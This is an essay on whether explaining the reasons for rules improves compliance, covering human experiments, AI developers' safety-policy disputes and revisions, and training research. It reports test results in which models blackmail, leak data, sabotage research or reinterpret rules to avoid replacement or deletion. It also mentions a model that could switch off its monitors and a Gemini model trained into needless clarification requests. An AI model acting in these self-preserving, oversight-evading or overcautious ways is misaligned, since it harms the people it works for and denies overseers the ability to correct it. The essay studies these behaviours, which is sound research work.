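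People also judge rule-breaking differently when they are asked about blame as well. In a further experiment, Struchiner and colleagues had 364 people rate whether someone had broken a rule, on a scale from 1 to 7. When participants did not also have to judge moral blame, they gave nearly the same rating to harmless conduct that broke the rule's wording (3.46) and to conduct that defeated only its purpose (3.54). When they had to judge blame as well, the rating for harmless breaches rose to 4.58, while the rating for conduct that defeated only the purpose hardly changed. One explanation is that people who can say separately that someone did nothing wrong no longer feel they have to deny that he broke the rule. A company that explains its rules could therefore ask staff who want an exception to state whether their plan breaks the rule before they argue that it is harmless.

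### Stated purposes and guessed ones

None of these experiments compared people who were told a rule's purpose with people who saw only its words. The second group would have guessed the purpose. People can work out why disabled parking exists, for example, so printing the reason on the sign would probably change few people's judgments. The experiments show that purposes affect judgments, but not how much a company gains by writing them down.

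The purpose of a developer's rule is harder to guess than that of a parking sign. An outsider, or even a new employee, would struggle to work out why Anthropic counts a doubling in the rate of AI progress but ignores a smaller increase. Staff who can't find the reason will still assume one, and their assumptions may differ. Garcia and colleagues define the spirit of a law as its perceived intention partly because people often don't know the real one, and they note that people tend to reason in ways that suit themselves. An engineer in a hurry who has to guess why a rule exists is likely to settle on a purpose that her plan satisfies. If the company has stated the purpose, she would at least have to dispute it before substituting her own.

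The participants also had nothing to gain. Nobody in Garcia's experiments faced a real fine, and the children did not want Timmy's books. A manager whose promotion depends on a launch has much more reason to decide that a breach is harmless, so the experiments may understate how far a stated reason encourages exceptions. On the other hand, Struchiner and colleagues speculate that people may stay close to a rule's words when others will review their decisions, because the text is easier to defend than a theory about its purpose. If they are right, the same employee might read a policy loosely in a private conversation and literally in a document that a regulator will see.

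### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had a public dispute of this kind in February 2026, after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The framework bars the company from releasing a model rated High until it has safeguards in place, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI listed several, including automated monitoring and limiting advanced capabilities to trusted users.

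Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's policy requires special protections against the model itself going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before the release.

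OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it needed the extra protections only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the relevant documents, "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

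The two sides disagreed about whether the rule had one condition or two. A few more words would have settled it, such as "and only if the model can also operate independently for long periods". Either of these invented rationales would also have shown which reading the company intended:

> A model that is good at hacking could switch off the systems that monitor it, even during a short task.

> A model that is good at hacking can escape our control only if it can also carry out a long plan without supervision.

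The first supports the Midas Project's reading, because a model could do the damage without long-range autonomy. The second supports OpenAI's.

A rationale like one of these would have helped OpenAI's staff before the launch, when they could still have added protections or delayed the model. It would have helped outsiders only if OpenAI had also published it before then. OpenAI said it clarified the rule in the safety report it released with the model. By that point, accepting the stricter reading would have meant launching in breach of its own policy. The explanation may describe exactly what the drafters had in mind, but readers can't tell that from a document written for the launch. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model.

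Even if everyone had accepted OpenAI's reading, they could still have disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown it in proxy evaluations, which are tests of related abilities, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked it, particularly since an earlier, less advanced model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

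OpenAI applied its cybersecurity safeguards even though it wasn't sure the model had reached the threshold, but when it couldn't measure autonomy definitively, it relied on proxy tests and did not apply the extra safeguards. There could be a good reason for the difference, for example if the proxy results were far from worrying. As with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, staff could have judged this better if the company had said which mistake it most wanted to avoid. Outsiders would also have needed the test results.

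The argument also had legal consequences, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published policies. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Three days late

Anthropic had found some smaller lapses in 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its own policy. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, published that October, describes a few instances where it "fell short of meeting the full letter of its requirements". The company had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It was also unclear how and where the company should note changes to its placeholder evaluations, the provisional tests it used until it had better ones.

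The dates alone showed that the evaluations were late, but a rationale could have helped people judge how much this mattered. Suppose the policy had said, "We test on this schedule so that we notice a dangerous capability before a model reaches our threshold, and we assume that little changes within a few weeks." A three-day delay would then be trivial for a model far below the threshold, but more serious for one that had nearly reached it in the previous tests. Staff who knew this could also decide whether to hurry the tests or finish them properly and report the delay. Outsiders could judge how serious the delay was if Anthropic told them how close the model had been to the threshold.

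The confusion about where to note changes had a simpler cause, an incomplete rule. If staff had known that the notes were there to let readers compare one set of results with the next, they might have realised that a private file was not enough. An instruction to list every change in the next public report would have been clearer still, and nobody would have needed to interpret it.

The phrase "full letter" suggests that Anthropic thought it had kept to the policy's purpose, and it may well have. But a company that judges its own breach against a purpose can easily conclude that the breach was harmless, especially if it never wrote the purpose down. In one experiment by Garcia and colleagues, people imagined driving at 57 miles per hour where the limit was 55. Most of them admitted that this was illegal, but none thought they should get a ticket.

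Because Anthropic had committed to a fixed testing schedule, its three-day delay was a clear breach. If it had promised only to test "often enough to notice dangerous capabilities", nobody could have shown that it was late, and it might not have noticed or disclosed the lapse. An explanation is most useful alongside a definite rule, because staff then have to admit a breach before they explain why it was minor.

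### When the reason never reaches the worker

Small departures from a testing schedule are tolerable, but small departures from some safety limits are not, and staff may be unable to tell the difference from the numbers alone. On September 30, 1999, three workers were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor at JCO's plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Too much enriched uranium came together in one place and set off a nuclear chain reaction, which continued intermittently for about 20 hours. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, 119 people received more than 1 millisievert of radiation, and two of the three workers received fatal doses.

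The danger in such work rises sharply once the uranium exceeds a certain amount. Below that amount, any chain reaction dies out, and above it the reaction sustains itself. The amount also depends on the shape of the container and what surrounds it, so batches that are harmless in separate containers can kill people when somebody combines them. A worker who knows only the limit could reasonably suppose that going slightly over it is only slightly more dangerous. If he has gone over it before without harm, he may also conclude that the limit is too cautious. One sentence explaining chain reactions would correct both mistakes.

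Inadequate training contributed to the accident at Tokaimura, which makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the workers did not understand the danger. Poor regulatory oversight and a weak safety culture also contributed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sent three experts to the site, blamed "human error and serious breaches of safety principles", a much broader diagnosis than a missing explanation. The accident therefore doesn't establish that the workers would have lived if somebody had told them why the limit existed.

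The company's own instructions were also part of the problem. *Criticality Accident at Fuel Fabrication Plant*, a case study from American radiological safety training, identifies two departures from the procedures that JCO's licence authorised. In the less serious one, workers followed JCO's written procedures and dissolved uranium in open 10-litre steel buckets instead of the proper vessel. An explanation in the licence would not have helped these workers if they never saw it.

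In that case, whoever wrote the buckets into the procedure most needed to know the reason for the rule. Anyone who rewrites a safety rule for daily use has to know which details matter, because one that seems merely inconvenient may be what keeps people alive. A company under pressure might still ignore the reason, so somebody outside it has to check. After reviewing the official reports on Tokaimura, staff at the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, judged that their own oversight programme already made a similar accident unlikely at commercial fuel plants in the United States.

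AI developers also turn their policies into checklists and internal instructions. Suppose a published policy forbids engineers from copying a model's weights to an unapproved machine, and explains that a company cannot recover weights once a thief has them. If the internal checklist says only "use approved storage", an engineer may think the rule is about tidiness and make a temporary copy elsewhere. She may not know the reason for the rule, even though outsiders can read it in the published policy.

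## What happens when AI models are taught the reasons for rules

A developer can train a model on the reasons in its safety policy, but it can't be sure that its engineers ever read those reasons. Researchers can also train copies of one model on versions of a document with and without explanations, then put every copy in the same tempting situation. Nobody has run a comparison like that on a company's staff.

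### Documents that people read and models learn from

A developer publishes a model specification, like a safety policy, but also uses the specification to train the model. Some of the text is ordinary commitments. For example, OpenAI promises in its Model Spec that in its own products it will never deliberately make the model less objective through system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Most of the document describes how the model should behave, and OpenAI admits that its models don't always behave that way yet.

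OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company combines rules and reasons. Users can't override hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone build a bomb, but they can override defaults, for example by asking for a roast when the model would normally avoid insulting them. A preamble sets out the company's goals and how it balances them. For difficult cases, OpenAI adds lists of considerations and short examples of good and bad answers. When a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, for instance, the good answer starts on the plan, while the bad one first asks the user to think about the ethics.

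OpenAI wants a model to use the preamble to resolve ambiguities, but not to treat it as an instruction. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and OpenAI does not want its models to pursue it "autonomously". This caution is reasonable, because a model that adopted the goal could decide that breaking a rule would benefit humanity more than following it. Similarly, an employee who knows a rule's purpose may use that purpose to argue for an exception.

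Anthropic relies more on explanation than OpenAI does, even for the few things that Claude must never do. OpenAI defends explicit rules by arguing that "be helpful and safe" gives people nothing specific to debate, that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, and that testers need a list of what to test. It also says that it writes mainly for human readers. These are good arguments for having detailed rules, but they aren't arguments against explaining them.

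### Explanations compared with extra rules

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether explanations help by writing three specifications around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added substantial explanations of the reasons for each rule. The third instead divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. Without this match in length, the explained version might have done better simply because it gave the model more to learn from.

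The researchers used each specification to train models in two stages. In the first, called midtraining, a model learns from synthetic documents that discuss the specification, such as memos, blog posts and case studies. In the second, called alignment fine-tuning, it learns from sample conversations in which an assistant follows the specification. The amount of training text was the same for all three specifications.

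The models then faced a test of agentic misalignment, which means harmful behaviour by an AI system carrying out tasks on its own. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. The sample conversations had contained nothing like this situation, so the model had to extend what it had learned.

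Both explanations and subrules reduced misaligned behaviour compared with the bare rules. Li and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found a pattern they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. They report these rates for two models from the Qwen family:

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
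| Five rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |

Explanations did clearly better than subrules on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, the rules alone caused little policy misuse, so explanations and subrules had little to prevent.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a case of policy misuse in which a model justified harmful behaviour by treating its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. The model had inferred a purpose for the rule that favoured its own survival. If the specification had explained that irreversible actions are dangerous because people may need to correct an AI system's mistakes, this argument would have been much harder to make, since replacing a faulty system is one way to correct it.

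This is some of the best evidence against the idea that leaving out the reasons for a rule protects it from reinterpretation. The bare rules gave the models no stated purpose to exploit, so the models made one up. But the explanations covered why the rules should be followed as well as why they existed, so part of the improvement may have come from encouraging the models to follow the rules. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

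In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used another specification, written to discourage models from protecting themselves at others' expense. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why doing harm for a good end is risky when one knows so little about the consequences, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Many of these explanations gave the model reasons to distrust its own arguments for making an exception. Training in both stages cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 68 to 5 percent on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent on Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent respectively.

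### The same behaviour with different reasons

Li and colleagues also changed the reason while keeping the demonstrated behaviour the same. They first trained two copies of a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents explaining an assistant's cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences, for example choosing cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Similarly, the children who judged Timmy's library books reacted differently to the same act when they heard a different reason for the rule.

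According to The Decoder, the training documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value; including both in the same training data was not enough. That favours attaching a reason to a particular rule over stating values at the top of a set of rules, at least for models. The Decoder also reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

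The cheese result has been hard to reproduce consistently. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They tested whether the documents and the cheese conversations together had a greater effect than the two would have had separately. They found a clear effect of this kind in six of twelve comparisons, a marginal one in one and none in five.

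### Training on the reasoning itself

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attempt by Anthropic to stop its model Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. The average rate of such behaviour was 22 percent.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant in similar situations, keeping only those in which it declined to do the harmful thing. The rate fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again declined in every transcript, but it more often explained its ethical reasoning. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

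This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons as well as the three specifications did. The instructions that worked best also told the assistant to oppose deception, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to humans, even when it thought a rule unjust. The model may therefore have learned better values from the responses, as well as better explanations.

In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. About 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of the test-like transcripts. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one kind of test. While preparing the data, Claude compared each response with the relevant section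 of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit. This rewriting mattered a great deal. Without it, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

Anthropic's training showed the model thousands of cases in which somebody had already applied the reasoning, and adjusted the model until it produced similar responses. A reason printed under a rule gives the reader only one sentence, which she has to apply herself. The nearest human equivalent to the training is probably a long apprenticeship, or years of reading decisions like those of the engineers' Board of Ethical Review. A developer that wants its staff to benefit in the same way should consider giving them worked cases as well as a rationale.

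Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, which is closer to teaching someone the written policy. Combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In separate experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries responses and receives rewards for good ones. However, the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe.

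Anthropic had committed to a constitution that explains its rules before publishing this work, and Li carried out her study in the company's fellowship programme. This makes tests by outsiders and competitors more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the results.

### How well the effects last

OpenAI published a less encouraging result in March 2026. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three copies of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, another on the same number about AI systems that behaved badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through further training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

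The documents had the expected effect on the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on bad behaviour did about as well as the one trained on good behaviour, and both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. When the models carried out tasks on their own, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

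This doesn't contradict the finding about explained rules, because OpenAI's documents described fictional choices by AI systems, sometimes with reasons, but did not teach a specification or explain the rules in it. OpenAI also deliberately left out the safety training that would have followed the documents with demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Li and colleagues had found that training on documents alone achieved much less than training on documents and then on demonstrations.

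The result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that fictional stories reduced misbehaviour. The later training may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness and OpenAI used mostly mathematics and coding. A model might keep what it learned from documents only if that learning is useful in later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage from value-related documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction-following samples.

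Contradictory training does more damage than unrelated training. When Baines and colleagues repeated the main safety experiment on Qwen2.5, misaligned behaviour again fell sharply, to 6 percent. When they replaced 2 percent of the sample conversations with ones that violated the specification, the rate rose to 31 percent. Without the explanatory documents it was 65 percent, so they still helped a lot. But with 20 percent of the conversations replaced, even the model trained on the documents returned to its original rate of 67 percent. Qwen3 was less sensitive to contradictory conversations.

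An experiment set in an invented world shows that a model can discuss a rule correctly without following it. The model, which assigned crews to trading ships, had learned from documents about a charter that ranked crews by qualifications and whose turn it was, regardless of cost. In the first version, all 8,192 training examples fitted both the charter and a policy of choosing the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

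Baines and colleagues also withheld examples of two of the charter's seven clauses from the final stage of training. The largest model they tested followed those two clauses 53 percent of the time if it had read documents about the charter, and 19 percent if it had not. The gain shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. The documents taught the model to apply the charter exactly, but not why anybody had chosen its clauses, so the experiment tested the effect of describing rules more than of explaining them. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison of the three specifications with clauses withheld in this way.

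Google DeepMind adapted both Anthropic methods for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Its interpretability team wrote a list of desirable traits, trained the model on documents describing a Gemini with those traits, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that displayed them. The conversations improved results on all four of the team's safety tests, and the documents improved results on most. But the team spent many weeks failing to get the documents to work, and early versions of the model could name the traits before they reliably showed them.

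One of the team's mistakes shows why a model needs to know the limits of a rule. To teach Gemini not to act on unclear requests, the team gave it many examples of an assistant asking for clarification. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" The traits document that eventually worked best also explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team suspects this helped, though it did not test the explanations separately.

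### Rules that models read differently

Training can't make a model follow a rule consistently if the rule is unclear. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot that operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. One law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When GPT-4 was told of a deadly virus outbreak and a lockdown, it decided to lock a couple in the elevator for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

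He and his colleagues then tested 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. Five models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85 percent.

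He and colleagues measured disagreement using Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of judges who give each answer. If five judges can answer only yes or no, the entropy is 0 bits when they all agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers then took the five rules with the highest average entropy and told the judges to interpret them using one of twelve approaches borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or reading it broadly. The judges usually disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no such instruction.

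A developer could therefore get more consistent readings of a rule by saying how to interpret it, without giving any reason for it. But five judges who all read a rule narrowly may agree on an answer that its author would reject, and only someone who knows what the rule is for would notice. Courts can consult legislative history, the record of debates and drafts behind a law, but He and colleagues point out that rules for AI models have no comparable record. A published rationale could supply part of one, although they did not test this.

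The five models tended to read rules broadly by default, while most of the volunteers who judged cases about dogs in a restaurant followed the wording closely, even though they knew the rule's purpose. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but developers shouldn't assume that a model will apply their policies as their staff would.

### Why the results may not apply to staff

The most obvious difference between the experiments on models and those on people is the amount of teaching. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about a specification. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read them. No company will spend that long explaining five rules to an engineer, and an engineer would remember only some of the explanation. The experiments on people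 tested a paragraph or a short announcement, and either found much smaller effects or measured only attitudes.

Staff also have reasons of their own to break a rule. The test gave the model a reason to misbehave, but it did not reproduce pressures such as a mortgage, a promotion to lose or colleagues who ignored the same rule last year. An employee can also compare the stated reason for a rule with what her managers do. A model's information comes mostly from what its developer put in its training data, so the model is less likely to detect a false reason.

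The rules in these experiments also differ from those in safety policies. Li and colleagues tested whether a model would harm people to avoid replacement, the only kind of misalignment they studied, according to The Decoder. A safety policy is more likely to require someone to wait 11 more days before a launch. Most people already know why blackmail is wrong, but few could work out why a test should last 30 days, so a written reason might help staff more with a safety policy than these experiments suggest.

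Models that had only the rules sometimes invented a purpose that excused what they were about to do, and engineers under pressure may do the same. This hypothesis about how rules fail without reasons is the part of the research that carries over best to people. The company could look for this behavior by reading past requests for exceptions and counting how many relied on a purpose that the policy never stated.

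The results are more directly relevant to work that developers give to models. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development logs for threats, and that model will have to decide which conduct breaks a rule. The company could put the reason for each rule in the model's instructions, which would be much cheaper than retraining it. But Li and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers measured the effect of including reasons in training, so their results don't show how much a few sentences in the instructions would help.

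## What stated reasons do when rules are revised

A rule can stop making sense as a developer's models, tests and competitors change, even if staff and models still understand it. Someone then has to decide whether to keep it, and a recorded reason should help because it shows what the rule depended on.

Suppose four of the twenty-one rules in the invented policy depend on the assumption that outside testers find any serious weakness within a month. One is the 30-day rule, and another sets how long the company waits before it gives a new model to business partners. Then testers find three serious weaknesses in the sixth week. If the company has written the assumption beside each of the four rules, a reviewer can search for it and reopen them all. Otherwise she has to reread the whole policy and guess which rules depend on it, and she may fix only the rule that somebody complained about. Writing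 down the assumption also lets outsiders check whether the revision follows from its failure.

### Experiments on revising software

Software engineers often have to change a system after its designers have left. They call the recorded reasons for the original choices a design rationale. Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006), in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, tested whether having one helps. They gave 50 master's students in Rome an invented hospital management system whose requirements had changed and whose designers could no longer answer questions. Each student reconsidered two of the designers' decisions. For one decision, the documents gave only the designers' choice. For the other, they also gave the designers' goals, the alternatives and how well each alternative met each goal. The students first worked alone, then decided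 together in teams of five.

| Result | With the rationale | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Correct decisions, teams | 67% | 11% |
| Average time, individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average time, teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

Both gains in accuracy were statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02 for each), but the differences in time were not. On one of the ten decisions, no student chose correctly without the rationale.

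The result for teams comes from only nine teams, after the researchers discarded one team's data. Six of the nine were right with the rationale and one without it. Each team had to agree on five linked decisions, which may explain why the gap was so wide. If a team must get all five right and has a 64 percent chance on each, it succeeds about 11 percent of the time (0.64⁵). At 86 percent, it succeeds about 47 percent of the time. A moderate gain on each decision can therefore become a large one when the decisions have to fit together. The rules in a safety policy also have to fit together, since a threshold is useless without a test that detects when a model reaches it and a safeguard that works once it does.

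One weakness of the experiment is that it counted whatever most participants chose as correct. The researchers thought the most popular choice was also the most useful in every case, but the rationale may have led students to think alike, which would raise their scores even if their answers were no better. The students also had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, whereas a manager who revises a safety rule may want a particular result.

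Falessi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bratthall and others, with 17 participants and two systems, in which a rationale helped people predict the effects of a change. The rationale made participants faster and more accurate on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive, and the overall improvement was only partly statistically significant.

The format that the Rome students used has a feature that developers could copy. Designers record how important each goal is, and separately how well each alternative meets it. The benefit of an alternative is the sum of importance times fulfilment over all the goals. New technology changes only the fulfilment scores, while new requirements change only the importance scores. The invented company could compare 30 days of outside testing with 10 days of automated testing in this way, using made-up scores for finding weaknesses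 and for speed:

| Situation | 30 days, outside team | 10 days, automated |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.9 | 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.3 |
| Automated testing finds more weaknesses | 5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.9 | 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 = 5.8 |
| The company cares more about speed | 5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.3 | 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 = 6.1 |

The company would switch to automated testing in both of the last two situations, in one because it learned something about testing and in the other because it decided to accept more risk to launch sooner. Readers who see only the new rule can't tell which happened. A developer can say whether a fact or a priority changed without publishing scores like these, which would look more precise than they are.

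Designers seldom write their reasons down. In *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten (2008) say this is partly because designers make important decisions when they are already struggling to meet a deadline. The people who write the reasons also tend not to be the ones who need them later. In the Rome study's training session, students took about 17 minutes to document a decision from scratch and 3 minutes to update the document after the requirements changed. That seems quick, although a real safety rule would take longer to explain. Evidence for the benefits is also limited. According to *Design rationale* (2008), a review of more than thirty years of research, many projects in the field received little or no empirical evaluation.

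### The reasons for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is a good test of what reasons do in a revision, because the company explained its changes at length and removed something many readers cared about. Anthropic began with what it called its theory of change, meaning how it had hoped the policy would reduce risk, and then judged how each part had turned out.

| What Anthropic had hoped | Its verdict in 2026 |
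|---|---|
| The policy would force the company to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models | It worked. The need to comply led to better filters against chemical and biological weapons. |
| Other developers would copy the policy, and laws might follow | It worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and the principles informed early laws. |
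| Reaching a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded other companies and governments to act | It mostly failed. Models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them. |
| Governments would help with later safeguards that no company could manage alone | It has not happened so far. Governments moved slowly and gave priority to competitiveness and growth. |

The two failures made a third problem worse, which was that one company alone might be unable to implement some of the safeguards in the old policy's higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that nobody can currently stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic might therefore have needed others to share the burden, but it lacked evidence clear enough to persuade them.

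It considered defining the later safeguards so that it could easily comply, but concluded that this would undermine the policy's "intended spirit". Such a change would have kept the wording of the old promises while ensuring that they never required it to do anything difficult. Readers who compared only the wording would have missed the change.

In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic put more weight on its fear that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It argued that the careful ones would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Its central reason was therefore a forecast, which critics can dispute but can also check against what happens. The case for the change weakens if competitors turn out to be more careful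 than Anthropic expected.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early statement by the company, described this promise as perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. The word "pause" does not appear in the February announcement. An explanation of a change should begin with what changed, because a reader could follow Anthropic's whole argument in the announcement and still need an outside analysis, such as the one by Williams and Freund, to learn plainly that the promise was gone.

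### What Anthropic had said in 2023

Anthropic had given some of its reasons from the start. In the first version of the policy, it defined safety measures only for its current models and the next level of risk. It promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third, and explained that measures written any earlier would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". Readers therefore knew that the later levels would change and why. Anthropic activated its third-level protections in May 2025, and nine months later it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. Its decision to stop specifying safeguards so far ahead followed fairly naturally from the reason it gave in 2023.

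Anthropic also said early on that it published the policy partly because it wanted every leading developer to adopt one. This is the second hope in its 2026 list, and readers can check the earlier statement to see that the company did not invent it afterwards.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act. By 2026, the argument about competitors had become the main reason for the policy's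 structure.

METR recommended a broader exception in its original 2023 proposal. A developer could keep scaling if others posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, but it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. METR also wrote that the whole approach depended on accurate tests. Two of the problems behind the 2026 rewrite were therefore foreseeable in 2023, though people who knew only Anthropic's rule could easily have missed them.

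The rest of the theory is harder to check. Anthropic presented its list in 2026 as a rough description of its earlier hopes. The description may well be accurate, but when a company publishes an assumption only after that assumption has failed, readers can't watch for the failure or prepare for the revision, and they have to trust the company's account of what it used to think.

### Which changes the main reason explains

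A revision usually contains several changes, and a reason that justifies one may not justify the others. Using Williams and Freund's comparison of the two versions, readers can consider whether competition explains each change.

| What changed | Does competition explain it? |
|---|---|
| The promise to pause disappeared | Largely, if competitors are close behind |
| Security against state-level thieves moved from the company's commitments to its recommendations for the industry | Partly; the cost and difficulty for one company also matter |
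| The threshold for automating an entry-level researcher disappeared, along with the written case for safety that it required | Hardly |
| The policy covers safeguards one capability level ahead, where it used to cover two | No; Anthropic's reason was that detailed advance plans are too rigid |

The first change is to the policy's starting point. The old version started from strong safeguards and already let Anthropic lower them if others did not match them. Now Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Competition explains why a company would want to be able to lower its safeguards, but not necessarily why it should start with weaker ones.

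This difference matters most when Anthropic is slightly ahead. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the old exception applied only when another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, and Anthropic would add little risk. Now the company is willing to reach the threshold first. Anthropic could reply that a rival two months behind creates nearly the same pressure as one two months ahead. That argument is reasonable, but it weakens as the gap grows, and a company eager to continue will be tempted to think its rivals are close.

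Competition does little to explain the third change. At the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had promised to produce an "affirmative case", a document explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Writing one takes staff time, but it wouldn't let a rival overtake the company as a long pause could. The promise would be hard to keep if Anthropic could not honestly conclude that the risks were acceptable, but it could have promised instead to publish its best case and say where that case fell short. Williams and Freund note that the new Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis, so readers may not have lost much, but competition doesn't justify the loss.

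### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it as correcting design flaws. In thezvi's summary, he argued that a developer doesn't know enough about the future to choose binding commitments wisely, so it will sometimes commit to the wrong thing. He also thought that when staff find a rule's burden out of proportion to its benefit, they tend to follow its letter and neglect its spirit. He thought people should judge each revision on its merits, because it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general.

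Karnofsky argued that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. He said he had felt this pressure, although he did not think it had led the company to make any unreasonable judgments. If he is right, a strict rule can bias the evidence used to decide whether it applies.

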